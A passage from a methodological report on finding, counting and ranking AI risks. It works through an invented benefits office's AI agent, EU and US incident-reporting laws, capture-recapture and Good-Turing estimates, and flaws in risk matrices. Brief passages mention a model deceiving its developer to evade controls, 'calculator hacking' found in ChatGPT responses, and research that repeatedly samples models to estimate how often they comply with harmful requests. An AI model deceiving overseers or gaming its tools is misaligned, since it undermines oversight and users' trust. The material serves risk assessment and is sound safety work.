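AI has no equivalent on that scale. Participants in the NIST workshops mentioned a lack of incentives to report incidents, and one did not know where to report a model's behaviour rather than a security flaw. Within one organisation, though, a near-miss log needs little more than a shared document. Suppose a caseworker notices that the claims software is about to close the claim of a man in hospital, and stops it. Nobody complains, because nobody was harmed, but if the caseworker writes it down, the office has new evidence about valid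 claims that lapse and a reason to look for similar cases that no one caught.

### Legal duties to report incidents

Laws can make companies report harm they would rather keep quiet. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, describes the Act's separate duty for the most advanced general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, and New York's RAISE Act will cover those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

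| Law | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
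| New York | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |

The EU's reporting deadlines for high-risk systems run from the day the company learns of the incident. The company must report sooner if it establishes a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it may send an incomplete report first. Before informing the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This rule is sensible for AI because a developer can replace a model overnight, leaving investigators unable to test the version involved in the incident.

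Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postpones the main rules for one large group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. This group includes systems that help decide who receives public benefits. Article 73 is not in the postponed chapter, but the rules that define a high-risk system are. If the invented office were in the EU, the reporting duty would therefore probably have little effect on its agent before 2 December 2027.

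Whether these duties can reveal new risks depends on how a serious incident is defined. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the EU's list of outcomes that make an incident serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The list is closed, but it specifies only the harm, so a provider still has to report a death if its AI system contributed to it in a way that nobody had imagined.

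Some harms do not clearly fit any of the four outcomes, such as a family losing its rent support because of a late letter. Near misses are excluded because an incident must have led to harm. The European Commission (2025) confirms in its draft guidance that the Act does not require anyone to report ordinary "incidents". The Commission also says that Article 73 aims to "detect risks early", but in practice this can only mean detecting them after the first people have been harmed and before many more are.

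California's definition is narrower in most respects. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers that make up the model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This last item doesn't require harm, so it works as a kind of near-miss report. The flattering update to ChatGPT would not be covered.

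### Complaints and user research

Three months after the launch, a tenant complains to the invented office. She writes that the office refused her claim even though she sent exactly what "your chatbot" told her to send. The agent's records contain no such advice. The complaints officer could reasonably close the case as a misunderstanding, but calls her first.

The tenant explains that she was confused by the agent's letter requesting proof of rent, so she pasted it into a chatbot on her phone and asked what to do. The chatbot said a bank statement would be enough, but this office accepts only a letter from the landlord or a signed tenancy agreement.

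The officer searches older complaints for phrases such as "the AI said" and finds four similar cases. A researcher from the tenants' advice service then watches ten claimants open one of the agent's letters at home, and three of them paste it into a chatbot. The office adds a sixth risk to its register: claimants ask other chatbots to explain the agent's letters and act on wrong advice. The officer records the five complaints and three observations with the entry, and notes that people who struggle with official English are most likely to be affected. The office now lists the accepted documents in every letter. Before the office uses a new template, someone pastes it into several popular chatbots and checks the answers.

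The office could not have found this risk by clustering the agent's conversations, because the bad advice came from another company's product. That company may have records of people pasting in benefits letters, but it doesn't know which documents the office accepts. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that Clio can't show what people do after a conversation. Participants in the NIST workshops also warned of the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search where data are easy to get. An organisation with a good log of conversations may easily look for risks only there.

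Complaints have their own bias because they come from people who noticed that something was wrong, blamed the right organisation and had the time to write. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that people won't report problems if reporting takes too much effort or they don't know they can. One workshop participant expected mostly unhappy users to answer pop-up surveys. People who have stopped applying for benefits are unlikely to complain or answer a survey.

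Outside researchers can notice problems that a company has no reason to look for, but they rarely have access to its data. The workshop participants pointed out that much of the relevant information is proprietary. A researcher who does find a flaw may have trouble reporting it to someone who can act on it. California's law helps a little by letting members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, but most flaws researchers find will not qualify.

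### Finding problems before many people meet them

All these methods depend on somebody having used the system, and often on somebody having been harmed. Developers can reduce the number of people exposed by testing new models on old conversations. Williams and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and they search the replies for misbehaviour. A retrospective test on GPT-5.1 showed that this method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release.

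The method is less reliable for estimating how often a failure will occur. It predicted about 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 21 times higher. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the real service, and they may be able to fix those differences.

Other limits will be harder to remove. The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the test doesn't show how people adapt to it. Old conversations also don't contain uses that only the new model makes possible. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million.

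Outsiders could use a version of the same method to estimate roughly how common a known failure is. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. The estimated rates were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. The experiment doesn't show whether outsiders would also discover new failures this way.

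The benefits office could do much the same by running last month's applications through each new version of the agent and comparing the letters before sending any.

Developers can also release a system to a few people first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

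Employees are convenient first users, but they may know too much to reveal some risks. Staff at the benefits office would understand the agent's letters and have no reason to paste them into a chatbot. To find the sixth risk early, the office would have had to start with a few hundred real claimants and give each the phone number of a caseworker who could correct mistakes.

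## Estimating how many risks remain undiscovered

The invented benefits office now has six risks in its register, and nearly every method it tried added one, so there are probably more to find. The office can't directly calculate what share of the risks it has found, but it can get some evidence by comparing two searches. If the second turns up mostly the same risks as the first, there may be few left, and if it turns up mostly new ones, there are probably many. Ecologists have the same problem with animals they can't count, and they developed much of the statistics for estimating a total from this kind of overlap.

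### Comparing two searches

To estimate how many fish are in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and let them go. If a second catch includes half of the marked fish, it probably includes about half of all the fish. This method is called capture-recapture, and its simplest formula is N = n₁ × n₂ / m, where N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches, and m is the number of fish in both.

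Suppose the invented office plans to extend its agent to disability benefits, and two teams search separately for risks. Team A finds 20 and team B finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25, so their coverage is about 83% and about five risks remain undiscovered.

When the counts are small, statisticians often prefer Chapman's version, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, which gives 29.5 here. It also works when the teams find no risks in common, whereas the simple formula would divide by zero.

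### Counting what turned up only once

Two other estimators need only one list, as long as it records how often each type of problem occurred. In the invented office, a contractor logs 200 problems with the agent's letters and sorts them into 40 types. Eighteen types occur once and six occur twice.

The Good-Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next finding is of a new type by dividing the number of types seen once by the number of findings. Here, that chance is about 18 / 200 = 9%. This works because 18 of the 200 findings have a type that appears in none of the other 199, so each of them would have been of a new type if it had come last.

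The estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's mean squared error is at most about 0.62/n for n findings. For 200 findings, that is a typical error of up to 5.6 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 4% or 14%.

The statistician Anne Chao devised a lower bound on the total number of types. If f₁ types occur once and f₂ occur twice, at least f₁² / (2f₂) types are probably still unseen. The contractor has seen 40 types, 18 of them once and 6 twice, so the bound is 40 + 18² / (2 × 6) = 67.

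The bound follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Suppose each type turns up at random, λ times on average, where λ can differ between types. The expected numbers of types seen zero, one and two times, written f₀, f₁ and f₂, are the sums of e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2 over all types. The inequality then gives f₀ ≥ f₁²/(2f₂), with equality only if all types are equally common. Real problems vary a lot in how common they are, so the true total is probably above 67.

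The two results are consistent. If at least 27 unseen types together have a 9% chance of being the next finding, each has an average chance of about one in 300 or less, so the contractor could work for a long time and still miss most of them.

### What the sample represents

Software testers already use the Good-Turing estimator. *STADS* (2018) treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and applies the estimator to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. The estimate helps a security team decide whether to keep fuzzing, but it applies to the tool's inputs, and people may use the program quite differently.

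*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to user reports. It argues that a release decision should depend on how many users will encounter an undiscovered defect, because ten defects in an obscure menu may matter less than one on the sign-in screen. The method needs a record of each encounter, because a bug list with one entry per defect would make every defect look as if it had occurred once.

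The estimate is an upper bound only on average, although the paper calls it a conservative one. In the paper's simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 50 user encounters, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true value averaged 7.7%, but the estimate was below the true value in 43% of the samples. A team that wants protection against an unlucky sample needs to add a margin.

A more basic limitation is that the contractor's 9% applies to the next finding in its audit, which used simulated applicants, and not to the next real applicant. To estimate the figure for real applicants, the office would need a random sample of real letters.

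### How the assumptions fail

The two-team formula assumes that the teams search independently. If both start from the same taxonomy, they will tend to find the same risks. They might then share 14 risks instead of 10, and the estimated total would fall to 21, the number they had already found. The office would think it had finished, even though the extra overlap came from the shared taxonomy. Two lists from one language model have the same problem.

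Some risks are also easier to find than others. Both teams find the obvious ones and miss the obscure ones, so the overlap is again too large and the estimate too low.

Teams that divide up the work cause the opposite error. They find fewer of the same risks, so the estimated total is too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a study that extracted citations by label and by name. An author needs only one of the two to cite something, so 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name, and this low overlap inflated the estimated total.

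An assessor also has to decide which findings count as the same. The table shows how small changes affect the invented estimates.

| Change | Estimated total before | Estimated total after |
|---|---|---|
| The two teams share 14 risks instead of 10 | 30 | 21 |
| The two teams share only 4 risks | 30 | 75 |
| The contractor merges four types seen once into two types seen twice | 67 | 50 |
| The contractor splits two types seen twice into four types seen once | 67 | about 103 |

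Either of the contractor's changes could be reasonable. For example, "invents a deadline" and "invents a document requirement" could count as two types or one. The problem is just as large with real data. For the two workshops at the blood-thinner clinic, the simple formula estimates about 258 risks if only full matches count and about 157 if partial matches count too.

False alarms can inflate the estimates because they often occur only once. The security company Snyk (2026) had a language model review the same code five times with the same prompt. Of 161 findings not on the company's reference list, 80 appeared in only one review and 22 in all five. Some of the 80 may be real flaws, but an assessor who counts all of them without checking them first will probably overestimate how many flaws remain undiscovered.

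The most serious limitation is that a rare catastrophe may never enter the sample. If a type of failure makes up one in 100,000 findings, a list of 200 has a 0.2% chance of including it. Such a rare type also adds almost nothing to the Good-Turing estimate, which weights each type by how often it occurs and ignores how much harm it does. If the contractor logged 1,600 more findings, all misspelt street names, a type already seen many times, the estimate would fall from 9% to 1%, but a rare catastrophe would be no less likely.

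### Tests against a known total

Software engineers have tested capture-recapture on documents with a known number of defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from professionals at a NASA centre who had each inspected requirements documents alone. Each of the eight document versions had 15 to 29 known defects and six to eight inspectors. The researchers grouped these inspectors into every possible smaller team and compared the results of six estimators with the true totals.

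Most estimates were too low. With two or three inspectors, no estimator met the researchers' standard, which was a median error within 20% and no extreme misses. The best estimator for three inspectors was 27% too low in the median case. With four or more inspectors, the estimators that allow for some defects being harder to find than others had the smallest median errors. Chao's estimators came closest to the true number in many cases but were occasionally far too high. The worst estimate for a team of three was 15 times the true number.

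Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife, which estimates the total number of defects by extrapolating from the number that only one or a few inspectors found. They also suggest distrusting a Chao estimate that is more than about 50% higher than the other estimates.

These conditions made estimation easier than it would be in an AI risk assessment. The defects were known beforehand, so false alarms could be discarded, and two people had matched up inspectors' different descriptions of the same defect. Two teams are therefore too few for the invented office, and its estimate of 30 would probably be too low even if the teams had never seen the same taxonomy.

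A newer experiment shows how much independence matters. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used several incomplete logs to estimate how many actions software agents had taken, while a separate ledger recorded the true number. In the main condition, an outage hit two of the logs at the same time, and a third record showed only the final state of the system. With all three records, the method's 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs, mostly for timing problems, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%.

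Without the record of the final state, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the same 277 runs. The two remaining logs were missing many of the same actions, so they matched closely even though both were wrong. Similarly, two teams that use the same taxonomy will tend to miss the same risks. A second team is more useful if it works from a different source, such as complaints if the first team used a diagram.

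Theodoro's simulations also show that nothing in the output indicates when the method has failed. In one, the logs lost slightly more of the actions that couldn't be seen in the final state. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. In another, matching records by what the action did, instead of by an exact identifier, reduced the success rate from 95% to 40%. Risks have no identifiers, so assessors always have to match them by description.

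### Forecasting rare failures that already have a name

Another line of research estimates how often a particular failure will happen at a scale nobody can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model may answer the same query safely 999 times and harmfully once. They call the chance of the harmful answer the query's elicitation probability, p. The forecast takes four steps:

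1. Choose a behaviour and collect a sample of queries, such as 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
2. Estimate p for each query and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to estimate, for example, the score of the worst query in 100,000.

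The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability, meaning the chance that a query produces a harmful output, among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes much less computation than checking for every possible set of instructions.

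*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows why a single answer per query isn't enough. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

Sampling on that scale takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model to make harmful answers more common. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This corrects for the alteration and lets them estimate a harm rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can shift the rate by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one phrasing is a poor guide to the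 rate for another.

The method requires access to the model's internals, which a city office rarely has. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents an alternative for models that outsiders can only query. This alternative works towards severe behaviour in stages and combines the probability of each stage given the one before.

These methods could help the office estimate how often its agent will invent a deadline. They can't reveal a seventh risk, because the researcher must first choose a behaviour and a way to recognise it. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries resemble those in real use. They did not study what happens when people change how they use a model, which is how some of the office's risks arose.

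### Checking a taxonomy against free labels

An assessor can also check a list of categories by having a person or language model label real examples without seeing the list. Jaworski and Sutton (2026) did this in *The AI Risk Observatory*, a study of 9,821 annual reports from UK-listed companies. Their taxonomy has ten categories of AI risk, from cybersecurity to environmental impact. They gave a language model 100 passages about AI risk and told it to make up its own labels.

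The model processed 96 passages and produced 107 labels, many of them near-duplicates. Jaworski and Sutton merged these by hand into eight themes and concluded that no major theme in the sample was missing from their taxonomy.

Six of the eight themes match a category directly. The researchers placed the other two, data governance and model ethics, closest to regulatory and reputational risk. The estimate depends on whether these two count as matches. If they do, the two-list formula gives 10 × 8 / 8 = 10 categories in total, so the taxonomy looks complete. If they don't, it gives 10 × 8 / 6, or about 13.

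Four of the ten categories never appeared in the sample: operational and technical failures, information integrity, environmental impact, and national security. Since the sample missed categories the researchers already knew about, it could easily have missed an unknown one too.

Each passage also had to appear in a company's annual report, contain a term from a list of AI keywords, and count as describing an AI risk. All 100 came from a set of 30 reports by 15 companies. The check is therefore reasonable evidence that the taxonomy covers what companies disclose, which is what Jaworski and Sutton needed, but poor evidence about which risks exist. Companies have little reason to publish their own failures, and only seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed a harm that AI had already caused. A risk like the late letters would not appear in any of the reports, because the company wouldn't know about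 it.

### When to stop searching

An assessor has to stop at some point, and these estimates can at least make the decision less arbitrary. The assessor can use the Good-Turing estimate to work out how many more findings it will take, on average, to reach the next new type. The contractor needs about 11 at 9% and would need about 100 at 1%. If each finding takes an hour, the office can compare 100 hours of searching with 100 hours spent fixing the problems it already has.

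Plotting the number of confirmed types against the number of findings also helps. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that the number of types grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of observed failures. If growth followed that limit, each doubling of the findings would add about the same number of new types, so each new type would take more findings to discover, but new types would keep appearing. According to the paper, the curve still needs to be measured because existing taxonomies give only their final number of types.

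A flat curve may only mean that one method has found all it can. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team that used Claude to audit instructions Claude had written, until the ninth round found nothing. The paper treats this as evidence of consistency, not of correctness. When models from three other companies examined a test file with planted defects, each missed different ones, but together they found them all. One round in which a different searcher finds nothing is therefore stronger evidence that few risks remain than several such rounds by the same searcher.

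A test with planted flaws needs many of them. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) reports that language models tend to stop after finding a few flaws. One model found 91% of the flaws in files with one flaw, but only 44% in files with five. An office that plants only one flaw in a test file and sees the searcher find it may become far too confident in the searcher.

For severe harms, a stopping rule should also specify how rare a failure the search could have detected. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that no new type of misbehaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above a rate of about 0.003%, their detection threshold. Similarly, if the office reads 3,000 randomly chosen letters and finds no case of a particular failure, it can be about 95% confident that the failure affects fewer than one letter in 1,000, provided its readers would recognise it. At 40,000 letters a year,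 that still allows for nearly 40 cases annually. Whether that is tolerable depends on the severity of the failure, which could range from a misspelt street name to a family losing its home.

The invented office could write its stopping rule before the search begins. It would define what counts as a separate type of risk and count only confirmed findings. It would stop the general search when the Good-Turing estimate falls below 2% and a second group, with different jobs and sources, finds no additional severe risks. It would set aside a separate number of days to search for severe harms, regardless of the estimate. It would start again when the supplier changes the model or the office gives the agent a new task.

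## Ranking newly found risks

When the invented office stops searching, it has six risks and too few staff to deal with them all at once. The final phase of MITRE's Risk Discovery Protocol, PRIORITIZE, is a quick way to rank such a list without statistics. But it tends to favour risks the team already knew about, so an office that follows it closely could neglect much of what a wide search found.

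### From a list of concerns to a ranking

Ward and colleagues have the interviewers and the project lead work through these steps:

1. If the list has ten or more assurance needs, the lead picks the six or so that are most concerning at the system's current stage of development, and the interviewers set the rest aside.
2. For each remaining need, the lead names the worst credible impact of failing to meet it.
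3. The lead rates how severe that impact would be and how often it would happen, from Very Low to Very High, and explains each rating.
4. The interviewers look up the level of risk in a matrix.
5. The lead says what level of risk would be acceptable.
6. Together they rank the needs. Ward and colleagues suggest starting from the gap between the level of risk and the acceptable level.
7. They repeat the ratings for the system as it will be in regular use, and rank the needs again.

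The matrix comes from NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a guide to information security risk also known as SP 800-30.

| Likelihood | Very Low severity | Low severity | Moderate severity | High severity | Very High severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very High (over 100 times a year) | Very Low | Low | Moderate | High | Very High |
| High (10 to 100 times a year) | Very Low | Low | Moderate | High | Very High |
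| Moderate (1 to 10 times a year) | Very Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Low (less than once a year) | Very Low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Very Low (less than once in ten years) | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Low | Low |

With only six risks, the office can skip the first step. It fills in a separate card for each risk because the protocol rates only the worst impact for each need, and wrong drafts and invented deadlines could both come under the need "Accurate". The last column uses the scores in the protocol's report template, where Very Low counts as 1, Low as 3 and Moderate as 5. By the same spacing, High counts as 7.

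| Risk | Worst credible impact | Severity | Likelihood | Level | Acceptable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong eligibility drafts | An eligible household loses its rent support | High | High | High | Low | +4 |
| Invented deadlines | An eligible applicant gives up over a false date | High | Moderate | Moderate | Very Low | +4 |
| Approvals given unread | A fault causes hundreds of wrong refusals before anyone notices | Very High | Low | Moderate | Low | +2 |
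| Claims lapsing after repeated requests | An eligible household loses its rent support | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | +2 |
| Eligible people not applying | An eligible household never claims | High | Very Low | Low | Low | 0 |
| Wrong advice from other chatbots | The office refuses a valid claim until the applicant appeals | Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | 0 |

The likelihood column shows how likely the worst impact is, which can be much rarer than the error behind it. At a 3% error rate, the agent will write hundreds of wrong drafts a year, but the lead guesses that between 10 and 100 of them will lead to a household losing its support. Invented deadlines rank as high as wrong drafts because the lead has almost no tolerance for false statements in the office's own letters.

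The ratings also depend on the wording of the scale. The protocol describes High severity as major damage, loss or harm, so the lead reasonably rates lost rent support as High. NIST's fuller description gives death or life-threatening injury as its example of High harm to a person. With that wording, the lead might have rated lost rent support as Moderate, which would have lowered the risk of wrong drafts from High to Moderate.

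The office's agent is already in use, so one list is enough. If the lead had done the exercise during the pilot, the second round of ratings would have mattered most for unread approvals. In a small pilot, a fault might cause a handful of wrong refusals, which the lead could have rated Moderate in severity and Low in likelihood, giving a Low risk. In regular use, the same fault could affect hundreds of households, which would raise the risk to Moderate.

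### When the likelihood is a guess

The lead rated the likelihood of people not applying as Very Low because nobody had recorded a case. But people who never apply leave no record, so the true likelihood could be almost anything. The next table uses a plausible range for each likelihood and keeps the severity and acceptable level the same.

| Risk | Plausible likelihood | Level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
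| Wrong eligibility drafts | Moderate to High | Moderate to High | +2 to +4 |
| Invented deadlines | Low to High | Low to High | +2 to +6 |
| Approvals given unread | Very Low to Moderate | Low to High | 0 to +4 |
| Claims lapsing after repeated requests | Low to High | Low to High | 0 to +4 |
| Eligible people not applying | Very Low to Very High | Low to High | 0 to +4 |
| Wrong advice from other chatbots | High to Very High | Moderate | 0 |

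If invented deadlines cause a household to lose its support less than once a year, and the letters deter more than ten eligible households a year, the two risks swap ranks. The office has no evidence against either possibility. Only the chatbot risk has a fixed level, partly because the top two rows of the matrix are identical. Bad advice could harm 20 people a year or 500 without changing that level.

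Ward and colleagues also let the lead rate likelihood per use instead of per year, with anything rarer than once in 1,000 uses rated Very Low. If an office sends 40,000 letters a year and one in 2,000 has a failure, that makes 20 failures a year. If the impact is High, the matrix gives a High risk on the yearly scale but a Low one on the per-use scale. Ward and colleagues warn that levels from the two scales aren't comparable, but they expect the order of priorities to be similar. That seems optimistic for a busy system, because this office would have to rate every failure that happens fewer than 40 times a year as Very Low likelihood.

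### How the procedure can undo a wide search

Suppose the office's list also included data leaks, outages and four other standard risks, making twelve entries in all. The lead would have to choose about six by level of concern. Ward and colleagues suggest considering factors such as urgency and the effects of failure, but people tend to worry most about problems they have already seen or read about. A lead who has spent a year on accuracy and data protection will probably keep both, and could easily drop a theory about people who don't apply.

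The order of the steps makes this worse. The first cut is based on the current stage of development, and the later ratings for regular use cover only the needs that remain. A risk that is trivial in a pilot but serious across a city can therefore be dropped before anyone considers city-wide use. The final report still marks the dropped needs as relevant on MITRE's map, so a careful reader could recover them.

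A new risk that passes screening usually has no record of past incidents. The lead still has to rate its frequency, and can easily choose Very Low because nobody has seen it happen. That rating puts the risk in the bottom row of the matrix, where even a Very High severity gives only a Low risk rating.

For example, applicants have told the agent about violent partners. If the agent put a woman's new address in a letter to her former partner, she could be killed. The lead might expect this less than once in ten years, so the matrix gives it a Low level, the same as a minor inconvenience that happens hundreds of times a year, such as applicants having to phone to correct a misspelt name. NIST describes a Low risk as one with a "limited adverse effect", which does not fit a death.

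The bottom row also combines likelihoods as different as once in 11 years and once in 10,000 years. An assessor looking for rare, severe harms should therefore keep any risk with High or Very High severity on the list until there is some evidence about its likelihood. The protocol allows this because the lead and the interviewers can reorder the risks in the sixth step, but they have to notice the problem first.

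### Ranking errors in risk matrices

Other risk matrices share these errors with NIST's. Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) examines the mathematics of risk matrices in general. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains Cox's proof, which starts by defining risk as probability times impact.

On a risk matrix with impact on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical one, a line through all the points with the same risk slopes downwards, because a larger impact needs a smaller probability to give the same product. The borders of the cells are horizontal or vertical, so the line can't follow them. Where it crosses the border between a lower-rated cell and a higher-rated one, some points in the lower-rated cell lie above the line and some in the higher-rated cell lie below it. Some lower-rated risks are therefore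 larger than some higher-rated ones.

The office could make this mistake with NIST's matrix. Suppose it defines High severity as harm to between 10 and 100 households at a time.

| | Times a year | Households each time | Households a year | Level in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault A | 11 | 11 | 121 | High |
| Fault B | 9 | 90 | 810 | Moderate |

Fault B harms almost seven times as many households as fault A, but the matrix puts it lower.

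At the least, every risk in a matrix's top category should be larger than every risk in its bottom category. By Cox's theorem, this requires that no top cell shares an edge with a bottom cell and that no top cell is in the lowest row or the leftmost column. A matrix therefore needs at least three categories. Cox also requires that a small increase in probability and impact should not take a risk straight from the bottom category to the top, and that risks of equal size should get the same rating, at least in the extreme categories. Only one way of colouring a three-by-three matrix in three colours meets all these requirements. NIST's matrix satisfies the conditions on where top and bottom cells may go, if Very High is the top category and Very Low the bottom, but it can still misrank risks in neighbouring categories, as with the two faults.

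The errors get worse when frequent problems tend to be small and rare ones large, which is common. Suppose a two-by-two matrix divides both scales at 0.5, and each risk's probability and impact add up to 0.75. A risk with probability 0.70 and impact 0.05 has a product of 0.035, and the matrix rates it Medium because one value is above 0.5. A risk with probability 0.40 and impact 0.35 has a product of 0.14, but the matrix rates it Low because neither value is above 0.5. Every Medium risk on such a list has a smaller product than every Low one, so the office would rank them more accurately by choosing at random.

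Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The office's table lists four risks as Moderate, and the matrix can't show which is largest.

### The case for keeping the matrix

People who use risk matrices know that they are crude, and often use them only for a first sort. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues to treat first and which need no further attention for now. Using a matrix to decide what to treat first seems reasonable for familiar risks with long records, such as data leaks. But it is dangerous to set aside a new risk because of its score, which is likely to be low just because nobody has looked into the risk.

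Better design can reduce the errors. Levine's *Improving risk matrices* (2012) recommends logarithmic axes, on which each category covers, for example, ten times the range of the one below. These axes separate hazards of very different sizes much better than equal steps do, but they don't remove the problem. The office's yearly scale already rises in steps of about ten, and it still misranked the two faults.

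The evidence that risk matrices help people is mixed. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants. Matrices were not always better than plain text, but labels that showed how steeply the scales rise helped. *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from Cambridge University's Winton Centre, presents a design whose cells get larger as the risk increases. People using it answered 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly. If each question offered two choices, guessing would have produced about nine correct answers.

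It is even less clear whether matrices lead to better decisions. JPT, an oil-industry magazine, summarises a review of 30 papers that recommended matrices and demonstrated their use. The reviewers found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. Matrices could still be useful, since a small office's realistic alternative may be to fix whatever the most insistent manager complains about.

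NIST cautions that a risk near the border between two categories has to go into one of them, and that the choice can significantly affect its priority. For risks at similar levels, it suggests comparing immediate and future impact, adding up the harm from repeated events, and checking whether one risk makes others more likely. The last check would move unread approvals up the office's list, because a wrong draft does much less harm if a caseworker catches it.

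### Ranges instead of categories

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing categories with numerical ranges and probability distributions. The office can do this for lapsed claims by putting numbers on the path that its hazard analysis has already traced:

- The agent sends 400 to 1,600 repeat requests a year for documents that the office already has.
- Between 5% and 20% of those applicants ignore the duplicate, and the software closes their claims.
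- Between 50% and 90% of the closed claims are valid.

Multiplying the lowest values gives 10 lost claims a year, and multiplying the highest gives 288. The three values are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If each range is a 90% interval, and the values are independent and follow lognormal distributions, the 90% interval for the result is about 20 to 150.

The lead's estimate for wrong drafts was 10 to 100 households, so the office can't tell which risk is larger, although the matrix ranked wrong drafts clearly higher. The calculation also includes a number the office can easily check, because its own records should show how many duplicate requests the agent sends. But someone still has to supply the ranges, and people often make them too narrow. For a risk as new as people not applying, a realistic range may be too wide to help the office rank it.

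### MIT's survey of 272 experts

If there are no records, an assessor can get estimates from experts through a structured method such as a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study of AI risks. Of these, 214 completed the three rounds, which were held between September and November 2025.

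The experts considered the 24 risk categories in MIT's AI Risk Repository. Each rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

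They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
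|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

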